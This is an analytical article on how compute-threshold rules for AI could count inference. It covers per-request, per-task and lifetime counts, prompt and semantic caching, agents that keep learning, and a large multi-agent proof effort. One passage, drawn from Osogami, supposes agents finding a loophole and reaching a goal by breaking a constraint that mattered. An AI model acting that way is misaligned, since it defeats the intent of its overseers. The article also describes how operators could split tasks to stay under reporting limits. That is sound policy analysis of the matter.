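# What counts as a single inference run: cached results, reused outputs and agents that keep learning

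## Why rules count computation, and why the single run became a problem

Several governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) by the amount of computation that goes into it. A company that builds a model with more than a set amount, called a compute threshold, must notify officials, test the model for dangerous abilities or publish its safety plans. The thresholds in the European Union and California cover the computation used to build a model. Since late 2024, however, developers have drawn a growing share of their systems' abilities from computation done afterwards, each time a system works on a task. A rule that counted this later computation would have to define where a single run begins and ends, which is hard when a system saves its results for later or keeps learning as it works.

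### Computation, training and inference

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI processor, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, reaching the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of these chips running for a week, or about a thousand running for a year. In practice it takes more, because chips rarely run at top speed. Policy papers usually compare such amounts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

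A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters, often billions of them, which are set during training. The developer feeds the model a very large amount of text, cut into small units called tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. Training compute is the computation this takes. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, applies this estimate to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and gets about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

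Inference is the use of the finished model. Each token takes roughly a third of the compute it took in training, since the computer no longer has to work back through the model and correct its parameters. Llama 3.1 405B needs a little under 10^15 FLOP to generate a thousand-token answer, and it would have to generate about 45 billion such answers before its inference compute matched its training compute.

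A request is one call to a model, from the input to the end of the output. Asking a chatbot for a recipe takes one request. An agent, which is an AI system set up to act on its surroundings, makes many requests as it runs a program, reads the error message, searches the web and tries again. A task is a piece of work with a goal, and it can take thousands of requests or occupy several agents at once.

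### The case for training compute

Heim and Koessler argued for compute thresholds in 2024, when the American and European ones were new. Their case rests on scaling laws. Researchers have found that, across many models, more training computation goes with better prediction of text. Models that predict better also tend to be able to do more, including harmful things. Tests of what a model can do are a more direct guide to danger, but they require a model that already exists, whereas a developer can estimate training compute while still planning. The figure is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can check it against its own records without seeing anything secret. Because computation costs money, a threshold also spares small firms. Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, with the precautions a developer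 must take depending mostly on the results of that examination.

The current version of the argument comes from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They keep the core of the 2024 case and add detail on checking compliance. A developer would submit two estimates, one based on the chips and the hours they ran, the other on the size of the model and its data. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but a difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of a breach. They think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training begins that a model will exceed the threshold. They would also raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that it covers the ten or twenty most advanced models and excludes older ones.

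Erben and colleagues concede that the link between capability and pre-training compute, the computation used in the first and usually largest stage of training, has weakened, partly because of the stages that follow, known as post-training. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training and leave out fine-tuning, the later rounds that shape a model for use. Fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training. Apart from a small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14 per cent. Those figures soon became outdated. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of R1's compute budget for post-training. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), xAI reportedly used about as much computation on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as on pre-training for Grok 4, so counting only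 pre-training would have missed about half of the computation used to train it.

### The thresholds, and what they leave out

European and Californian legislators did include the later stages. The California wording in the table comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online collection of AI laws.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts towards it | Status in December 2026 |
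|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Cumulative training compute | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Training compute | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications | Enacted September 2025 |

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most advanced models. Like California's, they focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

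*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) compares the EU Act, the revoked American order and the United Kingdom's emerging, non-statutory code, and finds that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. The comparison omits the American states, but the finding also holds for California. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. But the law covers developers based on their training compute (and, for the heavier duties, their revenue), and the amount of inference they run doesn't change whether they are covered or what they must do.

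Two provisions bear on inference in a limited way. Erben and colleagues note that the revoked American order also required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster of that size can serve customers as well as train models, but because the reporting threshold measured speed, it didn't require a definition of how much computation to count together. In Europe, Ord notes, the code of practice that spells out the duties for the most advanced models requires developers to take inference compute into account. This requirement affects how developers assess models that the law already covers.

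Newer legislation has not closed the gap, though one bill comes close. The two AI laws that California's governor signed in September 2026 deal with auditors and verification bodies, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced more ambitious bills. AB 1 would lower the state's threshold to 10^25 FLOP, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may devote to frontier AI research, and running AI agents would count towards that share. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, point out in *Analyzing SB 27* that it leaves the percentage blank and that developers could game its measure of computing power. SB 27 would therefore count some inference, but only as part of a company's total, so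 it would not need to tell one run from another. Both bills are proposals, and a federal discussion draft, not yet formally introduced, would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### Inference before and after release

Whether inference counts toward a training threshold depends on what the developer does with the output. Ord, of the University of Oxford, divides model development and use into pre-training, post-training and deployment, and uses these stages to distinguish two kinds of inference. Inference at deployment answers users' requests, while inference during training produces training data. For example, a developer can run a model at length on mathematical problems and add the best solutions to the training data for its successor. Reports suggest that OpenAI trained its o3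 model partly in this way, using the output of many runs of the earlier o1.

The physical work can be the same in both cases. For example, a model might write a million solutions to programming problems. If the developer trains the next model on them, the computation counts towards that model's EU total, but if the developer only sells them to a customer, it doesn't count towards any total. If the developer sells them first and trains on them a year later, the same computation starts to count at that point.

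According to Ord, more inference at deployment could let a model below the threshold perform like one above it, which would defeat the threshold's purpose as a filter. Inference during training counts toward the threshold, but Ord reads EU oversight as beginning only when the developer places the model on the European market, so a company could advance a long way in private. That reading is open to dispute, since Ansari relies on legal work that interprets the Act as covering most systems a company uses only internally.

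Ord does not conclude that training thresholds are useless. The most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training, since large models also gain from extra inference, and current techniques for adding inference tend to plateau. A regulator who accepts this may still want to count inference at deployment too.

### Four objections to counting inference

In March 2025, Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, gave four reasons why that idea would not be enough for advanced agents and proposed limits on how many steps an agent may take on its own. The position paper bases its argument on what agents could do and reports no measurements of how often they do it.

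One objection is that scaling laws for inference are far weaker than those for training. Researchers had examined only some of the ways to spend extra computation on a problem, and the benefit varied with the difficulty of the problem and with the model. Without a stable relation between computation and ability, a threshold is hard to justify. Of the four objections, this is the one later research could most easily weaken. It may also set too high a standard, since a first filter can work with a rough correlation, and Osogami grants that the existing training thresholds are arbitrary and lack scientific grounding.

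Another concerns several people running the same agent on the same problem, together or without knowing of each other. Osogami is considering agents that use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves partly at random. Each additional copy raises the chance that one of them finds the best solution, but also the chance that one finds a loophole and reaches the goal by breaking a constraint that mattered. If, hypothetically, one run had a 1 per cent chance of finding the loophole, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent runs would find it is 63 per cent. Every operator may be far below any threshold, and none of them can see their combined total.

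Osogami objects that "it is not always clear what constitutes a single run of inference." An agent may store results and reuse them later. A different agent may pick up half-finished results without knowing that an earlier run produced them. An agent may also look up a document that took a great deal of computation to write.

A hypothetical rule requires a report for any run above 10^22 FLOP. On Monday an agent spends 9 × 10^21 FLOP on the design of a new material and saves its notes. On Tuesday a second agent reads the notes, spends another 9 × 10^21 FLOP and finishes the design. If these count as two runs, each is under the limit, but if they count as one, the total is 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP and exceeds it. The chips did the same work either way, and a regulator can't determine from the rule as stated which count is right. The agents' operators need not be trying to evade the rule, since saving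 notes is an ordinary way to avoid repeating work.

Osogami's remaining objection is that an agent that keeps learning blurs the line between inference and training. The agent first solves a problem by searching through many possible steps. It then fine-tunes its own language model on a good sequence it has found, and afterwards the model can do in one step what used to take a long search. Counting inference computation therefore gives a perverse result, because the agent uses less of it per task as it becomes more able.

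This has already happened in a narrow field. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, improved by repeatedly playing games with the help of a computation-heavy search and training its network to imitate the moves the search chose. Ord reports that the finished program reached 5,185 with search on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results, and 3,055 without it. The best human players were then rated in the low 3,000s, so the program played at a professional level even without search, using a small fraction of the computation per move. A regulator who measured only computation per move would have classed that professional-level player as a trivial program. In October 2025 Ord knew of no laboratory that had made the full cycle work for language models, so for general-purpose agents the objection was still a forecast.

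The objections about scaling laws and parallel operation concern how well the amount of inference indicates risk. The other two are more fundamental, because if they are right, there may be no definite amount to measure.

It is also hard to say what counts as a single run in training, though the problem is milder. Erben and colleagues warn that the idea of a discrete training run is becoming ambiguous, as some developers may be moving towards updating their models continuously, with no clear start or finish. Legislators largely avoided this difficulty by adding up all the computation a developer uses to train and modify one model, as SB 53 does with the original run and later modifications. The model persists through these changes, so the total can be assigned to it. Computation used for inference at deployment has no equally obvious place to be assigned. It could be assigned to the goal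 it serves, the period in which it happens, or the model or agent that performs it, and each choice gives a different unit.

The first possibility is to count by task, adding up all the computation that serves one goal, however many requests and agents it takes. The smallest case is a single request, the "inference call" on which Ansari bases a scheme of possible controls. Counting by task fits the worry that somebody will use an enormous amount of computation on one dangerous problem. But goals have vague boundaries, and the count would leave out the computation behind work saved from an earlier task, like Monday's notes.

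A rule could instead count everything that a company or a customer computes in a month or a year. Erben and colleagues suggest something close to this for models in continuous training. Under their proposal, a developer would notify regulators when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set time. A fixed period makes it clear where the count starts and stops, but a monthly total is the same whether the computation went to one hard problem or to a hundred million requests for recipes.

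Finally, a rule could count over a lifetime, including everything a model or agent has computed since its training began. The count would then include the computation behind saved notes and lessons learned at work, as long as the same model or agent produced them. The drawback is that this total can only grow. If Llama 3.1 405B wrote a billion thousand-token answers a day, its lifetime count would reach twice its training compute in about six weeks, even though the model had not become more capable.

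## Counting by the request or the task

### From one token to many agents

Any count of inference compute starts with the number of operations per token. For each token it reads or writes, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson write this total as 2N, where N is the number of parameters.

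Many recent models leave most of their parameters unused for any given token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. According to Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion for each token. It therefore uses about 1.0 × 10^10 FLOP per token, and setting N to the full 117 billion would overstate this by a factor of about 23. The formula also works best for short texts, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes. In long texts, relating each token to all the earlier ones takes noticeable extra computation.

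The larger units nest inside each other. A request includes any reasoning the user doesn't see. A session is a series of requests that share one conversation or working context. A task may take several sessions, and a shared job is a task that many agents work on at once. The table gives counts for each unit for gpt-oss-120b, using hypothetical sizes.

| Unit | Assumed size | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
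| Token | | 1 | 1.0 × 10^10 |
| Request | 3,000 tokens read and 1,000 written | 4,000 | 4.1 × 10^13 |
| Session | 50 requests | 200,000 | 2.0 × 10^15 |
| Task for one agent | 10 sessions | 2 million | 2.0 × 10^16 |
| Shared job | 100 agents, each doing as much as the one above | 200 million | 2.0 × 10^18 |

The shared job uses more than 10,000 times as much compute as any request in it. A limit of 10^17 FLOP would cover the job if the rule counted by job, but would cover none of it if the rule counted by request, session or agent. Developers can't tell what the rule covers unless it states the unit along with the FLOP limit.

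Counting by the request has a practical advantage because providers already record requests. Ansari surveyed four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) and found that all of them meter tokens for each request, with hidden reasoning as a separate item. A regulator could ask for those records now, but they are less exact than they look. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), which compares lone agents with groups of agents, calls the counts that providers report unreliable for comparing computation. When the researchers raised the thinking budget they requested from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 100 to 10,000 tokens, the visible text only doubled in length. They gave up on measuring the computation used and compared systems by the budget requested. Converting tokens into FLOP also requires the number of active parameters, which developers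 of closed models seldom publish.

### The case for the task

The argument for counting by task is that spending more computation on a problem makes a system better at that problem only. A hundred million requests for recipes use a great deal of computation, but none of the recipes is any better for it. The harms that a compute rule is meant to prevent, such as the design of a weapon or a break-in at a power company, come from solving one hard problem, so the rule should measure the computation spent on each problem.

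Ord's estimate of the value of inference counts it by the task. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord writes that ten times more inference "on the task at hand" often improves performance as much as increasing pre-training by 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude would.

The step about harm is the easiest to attack. Fraud and propaganda do their damage through millions of requests that each need little computation and solve no hard problem, so a count by task would miss them however large they grew. Counting by task therefore suits only the risks that come from solving hard problems. For those risks, the argument depends mostly on the claim that extra computation makes a model more capable, and there is a fair amount of evidence on how much.

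### What extra inference buys

In July 2023, before any reasoning models were on sale, Villalobos and Atkinson studied five ways of trading training compute against inference compute. They expected the rate to depend on the task. For most language tasks, one or two orders of magnitude more inference would make up for about one order less training. For problems that break down into steps or easier parts, two or three orders more inference would make up for about two orders less training. Five or six orders more inference would make up for three or four orders less training, but only where a computer can check answers with little computation and many attempts can run in parallel. They had seen this largest trade only in programming and formal proofs. The trade works only over a limited range, which Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* puts at "often a few orders of magnitude".

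Ruiloba Portilla repeated the exercise in August 2026, with scores from models released since then. In every period, the gains shrink as token counts grow, and past some point they stop. Models with more training score higher at any inference budget. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with ten times as much training compute reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts this difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude and concludes that it fits the 2023 estimate.

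The post's arithmetic is off, because 1.6 million tokens is about 14 times 111,300, or 1.2 orders of magnitude more. A ratio of tokens is also not a ratio of FLOP. A model with ten times the training compute is usually larger and uses more computation per token, so the gap in computation is smaller than the gap in tokens, by an amount that depends on the pair of models. If both had the size that makes the best use of their training compute, the stronger one would have about 3.2 times the parameters, and the weaker one would need only 4.5 times the computation, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. The two gpt-oss models, which Ruiloba Portilla compares elsewhere in the post, are much closer in size. The larger took nine times the training compute but has only 1.4 times the active parameters, and with that ratio the gap is one order of magnitude. Substituting inference for training therefore takes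 somewhat less computation than the post suggests, which makes inference a slightly better substitute and strengthens the case for counting it.

However, a rule can't use a single rate, because the gain per extra token depends on the model and the benchmark. The larger gpt-oss model gained five times as much per extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, another benchmark.

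The plateau is also disputed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps to break into. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no plateau observed. On shorter cyber tasks, AISI found that about 8 per cent were solved only once the budget reached 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to AISI's success rates.

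These findings conflict less than they seem to. Most of Ruiloba Portilla's benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, while a network attack is a long chain of actions, and the number of tokens a model can use grows with the time a human expert would need for the same work, as The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports. On short tasks, models reach the limit early. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two 32-billion-parameter models up to 16,000 tokens for each of 60 competition mathematics problems, and thinking beyond 12,000 tokens made the answers worse. Progress can also stall on long tasks. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) set agents to improve other models. On school mathematics, the agents made about 90 per cent of their gain in the first half of their token budget, and the last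 11 million tokens or so added 2.1 points. On harder tasks, they kept refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one.

So the premise holds, though the range over which it holds differs enormously between tasks. A model can stop benefiting from extra tokens after twelve thousand on a competition problem, but may still benefit after a hundred million when attacking a network. A threshold in FLOP per task would have to fall between the two, and it would mean different things for different tasks. That may be tolerable in a first filter, but a regulator would also need to know the training compute, because models with more training get more out of the same number of tokens.

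### A conversion rule, and a baseline that fits one token

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) make the most specific proposal for combining training and inference compute. Like Ord, they worry about models that stay just under a threshold. They measure "inference compute per request", which they distinguish from the compute needed to serve all users. A regulator would take any inference compute above a model's normal amount per request, convert it into the training compute it replaces, add this to the model's actual training compute, and compare the sum with the threshold.

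In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP for inference, but a developer uses 10^15. They count this as three orders of magnitude of excess, equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. They therefore treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold of 10^25.

The rise from 10^11 to 10^15 is four orders of magnitude, not three. The error matters little, because Pistillo and Villalobos expect most abilities to level off after two or three orders of magnitude, and the model crosses the threshold in either case.

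The baseline is a more serious problem, because it is roughly the compute needed to generate one token. By a common rule of thumb, training is most efficient with about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained that way with 10^24 FLOP has about 91 billion parameters, and 2N then gives 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which is close to the baseline. The mix-up probably goes back to the 2023 work, which uses "a single inference" for something that takes 2N FLOP. Requests normally return many tokens, and a 1,000-token answer from this model takes 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP, about 1,000 times the baseline. Taken literally, the rule would multiply the training compute counted for any such model by 100 once it writes a few paragraphs, so a model trained with a tenth of the EU threshold's compute would count as having ten times the threshold.

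The rule's baseline isn't hard to correct. If the baseline is an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens, exceeding it by three orders of magnitude means using a million tokens, or 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP, on one task. The AISI results do show an effect at that budget. But an agent rarely spends a million tokens in one request. It might make 250 requests of 4,000 tokens, each only four times the baseline, and none would count as a significant excess if the rule were applied to each request separately. So even with the corrected baseline, the rule only works if it counts by task.

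*The Inference Gap*, an ICML poster by Caparelli Piochi, notes that one agentic task can take hundreds of model calls, each with long reasoning of its own, and that tests of single calls miss what the calls achieve together. It also says the total "can far exceed the underlying model's training budget". For a single task that is very unlikely. If Llama 3.1 405B made 500 calls of 20,000 tokens each, the total would be about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a five-millionth of the compute Meta used to train it. The statement is true of all the tasks a popular model performs over its working life, added together.

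Caparelli Piochi would have developers declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call. This answers a question that Pistillo and Villalobos leave open, which is which of a model's billions of requests the regulator should look at. But it doesn't limit the number of calls, even though Caparelli Piochi argues in the same poster that the calls add up.

Pistillo and Villalobos raise two doubts of their own. Developers may not find it worthwhile to dodge a threshold this way, since every use of the model becomes more expensive. And in mathematics and programming, where inference can replace three or four orders of magnitude of training compute, the rule would cover models trained with only 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP, of which there are hundreds.

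### One run or ten thousand

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof. A proof checker confirmed it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the work involved in unusual detail. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. The Navier–Stokes effort took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens.

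OpenAI has not published the size of the model. If it used, hypothetically, 100 billion parameters for each token, generating the 130 billion tokens took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and processing the tokens that the agents read would add to that. If the whole effort was one run, it is reportable under the imaginary rule from the materials example, which sets a limit of 10^22 FLOP. If each of the 10,000 agents was a separate run, an even split gives each one 13 million tokens, or 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which is nearly 4,000 times below the limit.

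By common sense, this counts as one run. The agents had one goal and could message each other, and one company directed and paid for them. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That is consistent with a rough estimate of $15 million in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), which covers the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its problems together, at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

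It is less clear where the task begins and ends. OpenAI had set its agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and moved agents over to Navier–Stokes when it began to look promising. Different groups worked on different versions of the question, some trying to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth and others that they don't. OpenAI later used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. Partway through, OpenAI replaced the model with a further-trained version. When the proof was done, a different model, GPT-6 Astra, spent another 17 hours putting it into a form that a computer could check.

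Counting by model would split this effort in at least two places. Counting by task would require deciding whether the goal was to settle Navier–Stokes or to try out a new model on famous problems. The narrow reading gives 130 billion tokens and the wide one 300 billion, a factor of 2.3, which is not much more than the margin between honest estimates of training compute. The vagueness of the goal therefore matters little in this case compared with the factor of 10,000 between counting by agent and counting by task.

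Agents can belong to the same run without exchanging messages, so a regulator can't avoid judging their goals by looking only for communication. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents 12 hours each on tasks that a program can score. The agents worked alone, in ten teams of ten whose members shared a forum, or, on four of the twelve tasks, as one team of 100. In each case the researchers kept only the best result. Even the 100 agents that worked alone, and never exchanged a message, were plainly one attempt at one problem.

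The ten small teams did best. When the task was to write a difficult proof in a form a computer could check, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100, against 19.0 for the best agent working alone. The small teams also beat the single team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested one. A rule based on communication would count the ten teams as ten runs, each a tenth of the size, so developers would have a legal reason to choose the setup that also works best. The experiment also raises a problem for counting by task, because the same number of agent-hours on the same problem gave very different results depending on which agents could communicate.

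### Why evaluators don't have this problem

People who test AI systems rarely disagree about what a run is. Wang and colleagues gave each agent a task description, its own working environment and a scoring program, and each run ended after 12 hours. AISI stops agents after 2.5 million tokens in one set of tests and allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks. In both cases, the testers set the start, the budget and the end before the agent does anything.

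Evaluators choose these limits for their own convenience. AISI says that without the 2.5 million cap its models would succeed so often that it could no longer calculate the length of task a model can manage. It also says that the cap understates what the models can do. Because the evaluator decides what counts as a "run", a regulator can learn little from evaluations about how to divide up work that nobody is measuring. A company that puts an agent to work normally lets it continue while it is useful, gives it access to whatever earlier agents left behind, and starts another if the first gets stuck.

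### Who decides where a task ends

In ordinary use, the operator decides where one task ends and the next begins, so an operator who wants to stay under a limit can divide the work to do so. In the hypothetical Navier–Stokes case, dividing the work into three equal tasks would have brought each one under 10^22 FLOP.

Splitting up work can reduce performance, since agents that start afresh lose what the others have learned, but sometimes the loss is close to zero. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which agents speed up the software that AI models run on, compared one long attempt with the best of four attempts a quarter as long. On tasks about single operators, the elementary calculations in such software, the best of the four short attempts reached 102.6 per cent of the long one's performance. On tasks about whole systems, the long attempt won every time. *WybeCoder* (2026), which has agents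 write programs along with proofs that they are correct, looked for the point at which starting a second copy of a system beats giving the first one more calls. That point came at about 22 calls for an agent working step by step, and at about 1,200 for a group of agents that divide the problem among themselves. Anyone running such a system could evade a limit set above that point with almost no loss of performance. These copies were independent, whereas somebody splitting up a task to avoid a report would let each part hand its results to the next, and would lose even less.

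A rule could define the task by its goal, whatever the operator calls it, and count together all requests that serve that goal. A provider or an inspector would need evidence of the common goal, such as the same problem statement in thousands of prompts, a shared folder or a single account that pays. Such evidence often exists, but it isn't guaranteed. Wang and colleagues' loners shared no notes, and an operator can pick the best of a hundred answers on a private computer where no provider can see it. An operator with accounts at two providers can also hide the total from both, which is a problem for any count that depends on knowing who is behind the requests.

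For very large jobs the reply is still fairly good. Somebody at OpenAI had to start the groups, write the prompts, reassign the agents and approve the bill. Three days after the agents found the proof, the company could publish the number of hours, messages and tokens. A firm that does this and then reports three unrelated tasks is lying, and its own records show that the work was one task. Small operators leave fewer records, but a high threshold wouldn't apply to them.

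The objection is much harder to answer when the goal has no end. An agent told to keep a company's servers running, or to look for promising drugs, never finishes. Either its task count grows for as long as it works, which makes it a count over the agent's lifetime, or someone has to divide the work arbitrarily, such as by week or by incident.

Even honest operators divide their work in ways that affect the count. Before its main effort on Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave its agents some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, and OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. The Euler work took only about 5,000 agent-hours, against a possible 880,000 for Navier–Stokes, but it was the reason OpenAI moved its resources to the larger problem. Because the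 Euler work had its own goal and endpoint, a count by task would treat it as a separate run. The compute used for it would then not count toward the Navier–Stokes run unless the rule also covered stored results.

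## Results that are stored and used again

OpenAI reused a stored result when it gave the Euler solution to its Navier–Stokes agents. In such cases, the amount of computation that a count by task misses depends on what the system stored.

| Kind of reuse | What the system keeps | What it saves | What a token meter shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached opening of a prompt | The model's working state after reading the text | Reading the same text again | Cached tokens, listed apart from new ones |
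| Stored answer | A question and its answer | The whole request | Nothing, if the operator runs the store |
| Retrieved notes or reasoning | Text from earlier work | Part of the thinking | The length of the notes, as input |
| Preparation before the question | Conclusions about a document or problem | Part of the thinking after the question arrives | A request with no question, then short ones |
| Result from another agent | A finished or half-finished piece of work | Whatever the other agent did | The length of the result, as input |

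### Text that the model has already read

Before a language model writes anything, it processes the prompt, computing numbers for each token called keys and values. It uses these when it processes later tokens. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* calls this step prefill and describes it as the compute-intensive part of handling input. Prompt caching saves the keys and values. When a later request begins with exactly the same text, the model loads them and starts work at the first new token. OpenAI's guide for developers explains that a change near the beginning of the prompt makes the saved keys and values unusable from that point on.

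Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, an older version of the company's guide, gives an example in which a developer sends the full text of *Pride and Prejudice*, asks for its major themes, and then repeats the request. The first request writes 188,086 tokens to the cache, and the second reads them from it. Each request also has 21 tokens of new input and 393 of output. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, the 2N formula gives 3.8 × 10^16 FLOP for the first request and 8.3 × 10^13 for the second, which is 455 times less.

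That overstates the gap somewhat, because the 2N formula ignores the work of relating each new token to all the stored ones, which the model has to do even with a cache. A token inside the novel has on average half the novel before it, while each new token has all of it, so including this work can at most halve the ratio. Of two identical requests, the one that misses the cache still takes at least 228 times as much computation as the other. Anthropic's current guide, *Prompt caching*, states that the response is the same as it would be without caching.

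A regulator could get three different totals from the usage record of these requests. The "input tokens" field counts only the tokens after the cached part, so it is 21 for both requests. Adding up all the input fields gives 188,107 for both. Adding only the new and newly stored tokens gives 188,107 for the first request and 21 for the second, and this is the only one of the three totals that reflects how much work the chips did.

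Whether a request hits the cache often depends on factors unrelated to the task. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, measured from the start of the last request that used it. A user who waits six minutes before asking another question about the novel can therefore cause hundreds of times as much computation as one who waits four. OpenAI keeps saved states on individual machines, and when requests arrive faster than about 15 a minute, some may go to a machine that doesn't have the right state. OpenAI's bills don't reliably show whether a state was reused, because it charges the lower price for a repeated opening throughout the cache's minimum lifetime but doesn't guarantee that the machine reused the stored state.

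Caching matters most for agents, which normally send the entire conversation so far with every request. The hypothetical session described earlier had 50 requests with 4,000 new tokens each. With perfect caching, gpt-oss-120b would process about 200,000 tokens, using 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP. Without caching, it would process the early tokens up to 50 times, bringing the total to 5.1 million tokens and 5.2 × 10^16 FLOP. Only the session without caching would exceed a limit of 10^16 FLOP per session. In one agent deployment that OpenAI describes, more than 90 per cent of the input tokens came from the cache.

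AI companies count cached tokens differently. OpenAI counts them in full towards a customer's per-minute token limit, while Anthropic leaves them out. Anthropic used to include them, and it announced the change as a benefit for users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The companies set these limits to protect their capacity, so neither choice is evidence about risk.

For a regulator, prompt caching is the least concerning form of reuse. OpenAI keeps the saved states for at most 24 hours, and a saved state never represents more computation than processing the text again would take. The computation behind a stored answer or note has no such limit.

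### Answers, notes and preparation

A semantic cache stores whole answers. It converts each incoming question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the nearest stored question, and returns the stored answer if the two questions are close enough. The language model does not run when the cache returns a stored answer, and if the operator runs the cache on its own servers, the model's provider has no record of the new question.

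*Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) cites estimates that about a third of web searches and chatbot questions repeat or resemble earlier ones. Safe reuse is rarer, because similarly worded questions can need different answers. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) built a cache that keeps wrong answers, as a share of all questions, below a limit set by the operator. With the limit at 1 per cent, the cache answered 25.5 per cent of a stream of chat prompts and 6.9 per cent of a stream of search queries. An earlier design answered 16.4 and 3.5 per cent under the same limit. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports a much higher rate, over 97 per cent with about 2 per cent wrong, but for synthetic prompts that followed a fixed pattern. When the verbs varied, the rate fell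 to 84 per cent.

To check its error rate, the cache that Cui and colleagues built still sends the model a random sample of the questions it could have answered from storage. Two people can therefore ask the same question in the same minute, and one gets a stored answer for almost no computation while the other triggers a full request to the model.

A model that retrieves notes still has to think, but it can draw on earlier work. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026), Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues had an older Google model solve 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, and saved its reasoning. A smaller model rewrote this reasoning as short guides. Newer models then received the three most relevant guides with each test question. Across three benchmarks, GPT-5's average score rose from 76.1 to 80.5, while the cost per question fell from 1.22 to 1.04 cents. The higher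 score is slightly inflated because it uses whichever style of guide worked best on each benchmark. Passages picked at random from general sources made almost no difference to GPT-5's performance, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the gain.

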